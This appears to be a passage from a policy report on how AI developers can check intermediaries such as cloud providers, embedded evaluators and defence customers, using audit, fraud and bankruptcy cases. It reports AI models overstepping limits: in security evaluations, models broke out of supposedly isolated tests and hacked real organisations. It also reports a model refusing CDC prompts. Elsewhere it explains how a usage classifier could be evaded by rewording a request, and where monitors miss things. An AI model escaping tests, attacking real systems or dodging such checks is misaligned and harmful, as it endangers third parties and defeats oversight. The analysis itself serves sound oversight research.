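The best evidence on what happens when someone does check comes from pollution control in India. In Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

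The usual system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

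The sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, chosen at random, and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
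- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

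Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For one air pollutant, soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. In 73% of the audits, the reading was between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors may have chosen figures just below the limit because these satisfied the rules without looking suspiciously low.

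Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of soot and dust readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The difference therefore did not come simply from the new rules attracting more honest auditors, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

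About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues presume that factories cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. More reliable reports might have changed little if the regulator had usually ignored them.

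The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, with accuracy pay added later. A developer therefore cannot assume that back-checks alone would achieve an 80% reduction. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that accuracy pay improved reporting on its own, but it comes from comparisons they did not randomise.

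They argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, back-checks would do little, because auditors known to be lenient would get more work. If pay rose without back-checks, auditors could still take side payments. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. This reasoning seems right and fits the rule for honest reporting. Random assignment and central pay reduce what an auditor gains by staying silent, and back-checks increase what he risks.

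### What a developer could copy

AWS's position with the bank resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one, because the bank chooses and pays AWS and can move to another cloud provider if it finds AWS too strict. Anthropic cannot assign the bank a cloud provider at random, because moving a bank's computing takes months or years. But it could assign flagged cases at random to one of several reviewing firms, paid from a pool that every developer contributes to. AWS would supply the traffic for these firms to interpret.

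Back-checks would require fewer changes, but they have to include traffic that nobody flagged, or they cannot reveal what the first reviewer missed. Suppose AWS oversees 500 partners and has wrongly cleared 25 of them. If Anthropic back-checks 100 partners at random and each check finds the truth, the chance that it discovers none of the 25 is about 0.3%. But if AWS has protected only its most valuable customer, the chance of missing it is 80%. Random back-checks would probably miss a single large favour even though they reliably expose habitual leniency, so Anthropic should check the provider's biggest customers more often.

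Some partners would refuse to let a second company read their conversations. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that might help, in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic could arrange for a test account at the bank to send requests that look like serious misuse, then see whether AWS reports them. This would reveal nothing about real customers. It would test only whether AWS notices and reports known kinds of misuse, and AWS might act differently if it guessed the requests were a test.

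### Evaluators inside the developers

Developers have begun to bring outside evaluators into their own offices. These *embedded evaluators* oversee Anthropic and OpenAI rather than banks or other deployment partners. The same rule for honest reporting applies, with the developer as the agent, the evaluator as the manager and the public as the principal.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

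A group of evaluators objected to this kind of relationship in an open letter, saying that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Accenture earned $10 million from the evaluation and $100 million a year from the joint group. If a harsh report cost it a tenth of the joint business, a year's loss would equal the entire fee. Accenture could work this out without any threat from Anthropic.

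One argument for using a large commercial firm is that Accenture has many other clients, and a dishonest report could damage its reputation with them, whereas a small evaluator might depend on one developer for most of its income. Tom's Guide gives no reason for Anthropic's choice. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not settled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

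Working without a fee removes only part of an evaluator's incentive to look away. The research nonprofit METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to do the work, and an evaluator that hopes for access to the next model may write more gently about this one. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR disclosed both facts, so readers can at least take them into account.

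| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | AWS reviewing a bank | Accenture evaluating Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The factory | Researchers, at random | The bank, by choosing its cloud provider | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | The bank, through its cloud bill | Anthropic |
| What else the reviewer may earn | More work if lenient | More pay if accurate, in year two | The bank's other computing business | Work through the joint business group |
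| Who checks the reviewer | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | No published check by Anthropic | Standards not settled |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI divided the work among four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended, and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

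OpenAI says it wants outside assessors because independent public reports would give people a clearer view of how developers manage risks, and deep access would help assessors find failures it had not anticipated. It also says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. ITPro thinks political pressure is part of the reason. However, OpenAI chose the assessors itself, and ITPro does not report who pays them.

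OpenAI uses four organisations, so it cannot suppress every criticism by winning over one of them. But the protection is limited, because each has a different task. If Apollo Research overlooked a sign that a model was deceiving its developers, METR might never examine the same evidence. Transluce comes closest to back-checking, since it re-examines OpenAI's own tests, but none of the four is publicly assigned to re-examine another's work. OpenAI could add such a check by giving two of them the same question and records, and letting each publish its answer before seeing the other's.

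## Keeping the information an intermediary would lose

A developer that delegates oversight can lose information even when the intermediary isn't trying to hide anything. A cloud provider can compare only its own customers, and it may not know who is using a partner's account. If the provider makes a mistake, everyone who relies on it gets the same wrong result.

### Patterns across customers

If Anthropic reviews traffic itself, it can compare the bank's requests with those of every other customer whose traffic it receives. AWS can compare them with requests from other customers on AWS. A bank that keeps and reviews its own logs can't compare them with other customers' traffic.

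Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has got into the accounts of 400 companies and sends five requests a day through each about weaknesses in a common type of software. Each company already sends about 100 requests a day on that subject, give or take 10, so none will notice five more. Across all 400, the attacker adds 2,000 requests to the usual 40,000. That total normally varies by only about 200, because one company's busy day offsets another's quiet one, so the increase is ten times the normal variation. A cloud provider that serves 100 of the companies would see 500 extra requests, five times the normal variation in its own total.

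More generally, if an attacker adds *a* requests at each of *n* companies, and each company's daily number has a standard deviation of *s*, the increase is

(a/s) × √n

times the normal variation. A reviewer with a quarter of the customers is therefore half as sensitive. The formula assumes that the companies' numbers move independently, which would fail on the day a newspaper reported a new software flaw and everyone asked about it. It also assumes that the reviewer knows which subject to count.

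Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an operation against roughly fifty organisations, including several government agencies and targets in education, retail, energy, healthcare and finance. A retailer on the list could have seen only the attempts on its own systems, but Anthropic could connect the targets because it could see how the attackers used Claude. The report covers only operations that Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how many the company missed.

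Other attackers in the report worked through the accounts of innocent companies. A thief can sell a stolen access key or use it for computing that the owner pays for. The key also hides the thief, because the requests appear to come from the owner. One group used a single stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Attackers also stole a key for publicly available models from METR in March (METR, 2026). An owner may notice strange requests or a large bill, but only someone who can see several owners' traffic can tell that one thief is using all their keys.

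Even a developer may see only part of an operation, so delegating oversight to an intermediary can sometimes reveal more. Anthropic found a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 real users. The studio had told the users that everyone on the apps was human. No single conversation revealed the deception, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for ordinary role-play. The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to make pictures. A cloud provider that hosted all of these models might have seen more of the operation than any one developer.

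Companies can recover some of what they lose by sharing *indicators*, which are facts such as network addresses, website names and payment details that point to a known attacker. Anthropic passed its findings about the dating apps to other AI developers, and to Apple and Google, whose stores review apps. AWS could send Anthropic the time and network address of every flagged request. Anthropic could then discover, without reading any customer conversations, that flags at ten companies all came from one address. The alerts it receives under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are much less useful for this if they contain little more than a category of harm, since ten cyber alerts in a week could easily have ten different causes.

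Indicators help only after someone has recognised an attack, and recognising it may take the broad view that the provider lost by delegating. Attackers also change the signs that identify them. One espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products detected its software, and rebuild the software if it was detected. A match can also point to a victim, since a thief's requests arrive under the name of the company he stole from. A provider that automatically suspended every account with a match would cut off some of the companies it was trying to protect.

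### Users hidden behind an account

One account may carry requests from many people. This is normal for an integrator such as FIS, whose AI agents will serve many banks, each with its own customers. But there are also *proxy services*, which sell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. They run many accounts under false identities, and Anthropic cannot easily tell who the real users are.

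The largest known cases involve *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing it with Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

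| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

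These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports them as accusations. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, but outsiders cannot check its evidence. Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China and cites the copying as a reason for them. OpenAI and Google have warned of the same practice, which makes widespread copying more believable but does not confirm Anthropic's numbers. The large increase since February could partly reflect better detection.

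A cloud provider would find such a customer hard to recognise. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. According to Anthropic, networks like this spread their accounts across its service and third-party clouds, so each provider sees only some of them. Banning accounts does not stop them for long. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group.

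The end users may be just as poorly informed. Anthropic says Moonshot sent it almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers over ten days. These customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, and at least one, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, sent working passwords. Separately, a group of criminals sold what they called cheap access to Claude, but gave buyers a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

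Anthropic traced the February campaigns mainly through network addresses, technical details of requests and other account information, with some help from other companies, and did not need to read every conversation. A developer that lets a cloud provider review the content could therefore still ask for these details, and would probably keep much of its ability to link accounts. It would lose some of that ability, because thousands of nearly identical prompts were another sign of copying.

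An honest partner can help by attaching an *end-user identifier* to each request, a code that stays the same for one person but does not reveal their name. Suppose AWS flags 40 of the bank's conversations in a month. Without identifiers, it cannot tell whether the bank has 40 dishonest customers or one. If 38 of the conversations shared a code, AWS could ask the bank to lock out that customer, which is much better than suspending the assistant for everyone. FIS would need to attach two codes, one for the bank and one for the bank's customer. Missing or invalid codes would also be a good sign of theft if a thief who stole only the access key could not produce valid ones.

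A fraudulent reseller can make up codes. Even genuine codes normally work only within one partner, so a scammer locked out by one bank can start again at another bank that uses Claude. A code that stayed the same across partners would solve this, but somebody would have to keep a register of which people use which AI products, and many customers would reasonably object to that.

Anthropic also requires some suspicious users to verify their identity, and bans the accounts of those who fail. This makes fake accounts more expensive to run, but it does not prove that the verified person is the one using the account. One group in the September report got victims to complete genuine identity checks on other services and then took over the victims' sessions.

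### One mistake that reaches every client

Irregular, a security company, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, usually before developers release them. It does not oversee deployments, so its case is only an analogy for a cloud provider that reviews many partners. But the case shows how one supplier's mistake can affect several developers at once, and how long they can take to discover it.

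In the cybersecurity evaluations described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model has to break into a made-up company inside a simulation. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and in a few runs Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the connection.

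The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a different test and attacked Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Meta and OpenAI had reported similar break-ins during Irregular's tests by 7 August, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), and OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured test environment. Google was the last to report, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July, but the public learned of the cases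 one by one over seven weeks. Constantin argues that one badly configured environment is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of four models would have been evidence of what the models can do.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which the made-up company's name matched a real website. This does not fully agree with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents came from three different scenarios and shared only the open connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*) that a shared cause is not the same as a single incident. His point matters to Irregular's other clients because, if the name was the problem, only those who used that scenario need to worry, but an open connection could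 have affected many more. Irregular did not publish a total number of incidents.

Access to the raw logs was the remedy that worked here. Anthropic had the full transcripts, which showed what the models had done, whereas a summary of test scores would probably have shown nothing wrong. A developer that relies on AWS or an auditor could ask for the right to see the underlying records, at least when it has reason to suspect a fault.

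But somebody has to read the transcripts, and Anthropic's had been available for about three months before anyone noticed the incidents. Irregular points out that logs of hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have had to read more than 15,000, or 11% of the total, for an even chance. A full search can also miss incidents. According to Goryachev, Anthropic found a fourth, from January 2026, only on a second pass after it had closed the first review.

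Privacy rules also limit what can be rechecked in a deployment. If a fault in AWS's scanning software went unnoticed for three months, as Irregular's did, AWS could rescan only the last 30 days of Fable traffic because it would have deleted the rest.

A commentary in SC Media suggests contract terms that would help in such a case. The supplier would keep a dated record of the settings used for each test. If it found a serious fault, it would tell every client whose tests had passed through the faulty system, even if the fault appeared in another client's test. Clients could also ask which of their past tests were affected. AWS could do much the same for its scanning software. Records of settings contain none of the bank's conversations, so AWS could keep them for years. Anthropic could learn from them that nobody had scanned the bank's traffic between 3 and 17 March, but not what the traffic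 contained.

### Records that only one company keeps

The closest case outside AI is the collapse of Synapse Financial Technologies in 2024. Synapse connected four banks, which held the money, with about 100 financial-technology firms, whose apps offered accounts to the public. The banks kept most of the money in pooled accounts, which each combined many people's funds, and relied heavily on Synapse's ledger to show how much belonged to whom.

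Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. In May one of the banks, Evolve, told the court that it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had to freeze customers' accounts. About 85,000 customers of one app, Yotta, reported that they could not reach their money, according to Banking Dive. An initial count found that the banks held roughly $180 million, but customers' balances came to $265 million, which left $85 million missing.

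The court-appointed trustee, a former head of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), soon revised the estimated shortfall to between $65 million and $96 million. The range was wide because the banks also held about $31 million from interest and rebates, and nobody yet knew how much of it belonged to customers. According to *Chapter 11 Trustee's Second Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024), Lineage Bank did not have enough data to tell whether any money was missing for people who were not its direct customers, and the four banks had no established way to share data with each other. Even the trustee had trouble accessing the records, because only two former Synapse engineers knew the master passwords to part of the system and neither had answered her.

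She expected to find that the shortfall had begun before the bankruptcy, in which case the banks would have relied on a wrong or incomplete ledger for some time. According to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*, customers later received most of the money the banks held, but the trustee lacked the funds to establish the exact shortfall or its cause. No regulator had been watching Synapse closely, since it fell outside the bank regulators' jurisdiction, as S&P Global noted.

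AMG National Trust did much better than the other banks. It matched its pooled money to the dollar against Synapse's records and those of the app companies, except for two companies with small balances. This is *independent reconciliation*, which means comparing records of the same thing kept by different parties. AMG's result suggests that the banks could have detected a shortfall earlier if they had compared the records regularly.

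The FDIC reached a similar conclusion and in September 2024 proposed a rule, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts*, citing the banks' significant difficulties in obtaining and reconciling Synapse's records (FDIC, 2024). A bank could still pay another company to keep its records, but it would need continuous access to them, daily reconciliation and a yearly independent check, according to Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts*. An executive would also have to sign a yearly statement that the bank had complied (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The rule would bind banks only once the FDIC adopted a final version. Travis Hill, an FDIC board member, doubted that the agency had legal authority for the whole rule, and Fenwick expected higher costs for banks and app companies.

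A developer could also compare records from different parties. Suppose the bank's own systems count a million requests to Claude in a month, but AWS's scanning log lists only 940,000. Then 60,000 requests probably went unscanned, and Anthropic can ask why without reading any of them. The comparison has to use the bank's count, or Anthropic's if it receives one directly, because if AWS supplied both numbers, one fault in its systems could make both wrong by the same amount. Anthropic should also make sure it could still get the records if AWS or an integrator stopped cooperating or went out of business.

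Reconciliation works better for money than for misuse because a judgment about a conversation can't be checked against a correct amount the way a deposit can. Anthropic could confirm that AWS had scanned every request and closed every flag, but this check would not detect a reviewer who closed all the flags without reading them.

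## Supervising defence partners whose work is secret

Anthropic could investigate the break-ins during Irregular's tests because it had the transcripts, but a developer whose model does classified work may not have access to them. The US government shows classified information only to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their jobs, which excludes most of a developer's reviewers.

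In 2026 this problem became hard to separate from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. They disagreed about what the Department could do with Claude. Even if they had agreed on the rules, Anthropic would have had no way to check that the Department was following them.

### How Claude reached defence users

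US defence and intelligence agencies first got Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company that acted as an integrator, as FIS does for banks, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026. From March 2025 the Department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on Anthropic's partners' platforms. Other contractors sold the government products with Claude built in. In July 2025 the Department made an agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, for help in using AI.

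None of these routes let Anthropic see how the Department used Claude. Once Anthropic had handed the model to the Department or a main contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Software on Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything. The government offered no evidence against this account, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could still influence only the next model, which the Department and the cloud providers would test before anyone used it.

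Anthropic had more control over the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. In 2025, that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, but the refusals later became evidence against Anthropic.

### The dispute, from autumn 2025 to November 2026

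Anthropic's policy for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new platform called GenAI.mil, the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

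On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to name it a *supply chain risk* and shut it out of defence work or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

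Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a draft contract and said they were "very close here". On 5 March the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no real reason to think Anthropic would. She left the Department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

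The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in this case covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the person need not be hostile, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though Anthropic cannot alter the model afterwards. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*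 (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such petitions rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the petition because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

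The Department has stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Its contractors have to remove them from defence work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. But one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model even for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has assessed that figure. Investors seem largely unconcerned, since the company's Nasdaq listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

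### Who decides what the military may do

The government holds that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces operate, within the law. Unlike a company's executives, they answer to voters, Congress and the courts. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sides with the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

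This argument is strongest against limits that the Department would need the company's permission to exceed during an operation. Michael says Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. An officer with ten minutes to act can't depend on a company answering the phone. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had written that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument is weaker against a limit that both sides know about before they sign, because the Department can plan around it or choose another supplier.

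One of Anthropic's two claims was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A manufacturer is entitled to say this about its own product, and the Department could test it. The claim would no longer hold if a later model became reliable enough.

The other claim was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law does not protect Americans enough. No test of Claude could settle that, because it is a judgment about what the law should be. Congress has a better claim than Anthropic to make that judgment for the country. But Anthropic can still decline to take part, and even Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business.

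### What neither side could check

If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the disagreement about the rules would have ended, but Anthropic still could not have told whether the Department's uses were lawful. The two would still have disagreed about autonomous weapons even if Anthropic could have read every prompt and known exactly what the Department was doing.

The Department also had trouble checking Anthropic. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the Department would be running a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might secretly alter the next one. At a hearing in July, government lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures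 against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If models are that hard to understand, testing might miss a deliberately hidden change.

This is a serious problem, but it isn't specific to Anthropic. As Judge Lin noted, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model, and it never explained why testing before use would be insufficient. If the Department buys from another developer, it has to trust a different company, but the model is no easier to inspect.

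A developer that cannot inspect a defence partner's work may try asking about it. An Anthropic executive commented on Claude's role in a military operation to a company that supplied software for it. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's ability to do the job, and Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael still listed the executive's question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a risk. Other developers may now be more reluctant to ask their defence partners questions.

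### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published the main terms the next day and added to them on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two forbidden uses as Anthropic and adds a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and then lists limits.

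The models run only in the cloud, never on *edge devices* (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). OpenAI runs the safeguards itself, including classifiers it can update, and says this will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". If the Department breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. Some of this was still a plan. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud the government uses.

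The limits are narrower than they first appear. The models are barred from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Department dropped that requirement from its policy, this wording might no longer forbid anything. OpenAI says the contract holds the Department to today's standards even if they change, but the published wording gives a date for only one Department policy, a directive from January 2023.

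The March addition forbids "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance, including with personal data that the Department buys. It also keeps the models from the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement. But a ban on intentional surveillance would not cover one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

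OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. If the safeguards work as OpenAI describes, it does seem better able to check compliance, because Anthropic had no means of doing so. But OpenAI accepted the "lawful purposes" standard for use that Anthropic had refused.

### Three substitutes for inspection

Suppose an analyst at the Department gives a model phone-location records bought from a data broker and asks it to name everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. Even if the contract clearly forbids this, what happens next depends on how the developer enforces its rules.

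| Substitute | What the breach looks like | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual limit | Ordinary work: the model produces the list | The analyst's colleagues, or a contractor running the platform |
| Technical limit | A refusal or a high risk score | The analyst, and anyone who receives the score |
| Cleared company staff | An odd project or a strange request for help | An engineer, if the project is one she works on |

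Anthropic relied on a contractual limit and would probably have learned about the list from a journalist, perhaps years later. It could then have ended the agreement, but the copy of Claude on the Department's systems would have kept running until someone there removed it. Such a contract does little to deter violations, because the chance of discovery is close to zero and losing Claude is a small penalty for a customer with several other suppliers.

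Contractual limits still have some value, because most officials follow rules they have agreed to, and a government lawyer can point to the clause when a colleague proposes something doubtful. Changing a contract also requires both sides to agree, whereas a provider can change its usage policy whenever it likes, as TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* explains. A military customer that fears surprises therefore has good reason to want every limit in the contract.

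A technical limit works even if nobody at the Department wants to report the analyst. A classifier could block or flag the request. The analyst might evade it by leaving out the word "protest" and asking only which phones were near a certain square on a certain afternoon. The classifier would then have to distinguish this from the same question about a square in a foreign capital, which may be legitimate.

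Keeping a model in the cloud also puts a technical limit on how it can be used. A drone flying without a radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre, and OpenAI says its models therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons. But a drone with a working link could receive its targets from such a model. The cloud requirement would not prevent that breach, and OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

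Blocking also stops legitimate work. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and according to Steptoe the evidence included refusals at another agency. A contractual limit cannot cause that kind of failure, so the military has most reason to fear the limits it would find hardest to evade. A classifier that flags requests without blocking them would avoid such failures, provided that someone outside the analyst's unit reads the flags. Claude Gov already produced risk scores, so the Department could have let a few cleared Anthropic employees see them without giving the company any power over operations.

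Cleared staff can understand what a request is for, which a classifier often can't. An engineer who knows the analyst's project would see at once whether the targets were foreign agents or American protesters. But she sees only the projects the Department assigns to her. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's engineers knew about 10% of the Department's projects and three projects broke the rules, there would be only a 27% chance that they knew about at least one of the three. The chance would be lower if officials kept forbidden projects away from them.

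An engineer who notices a problem may have trouble telling her employer. She can raise it with cleared colleagues who are entitled to know, or with officials whose job is to investigate it, but she can't describe a secret project to an executive who lacks clearance. OpenAI also earns money from the contract, so it has a reason to overlook misuse, as a cloud provider does when reviewing a large customer. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many cleared staff it would have, how much they could see, or whether they could stop a use they thought was forbidden.

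The three substitutes work better together. A classifier can flag the analyst's request, a cleared engineer can find out what it was for, and the contract gives the developer grounds to object or leave. OpenAI's agreement provides for all three. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well they work, because the record of any breach would probably be classified too.

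## Deciding as a public body

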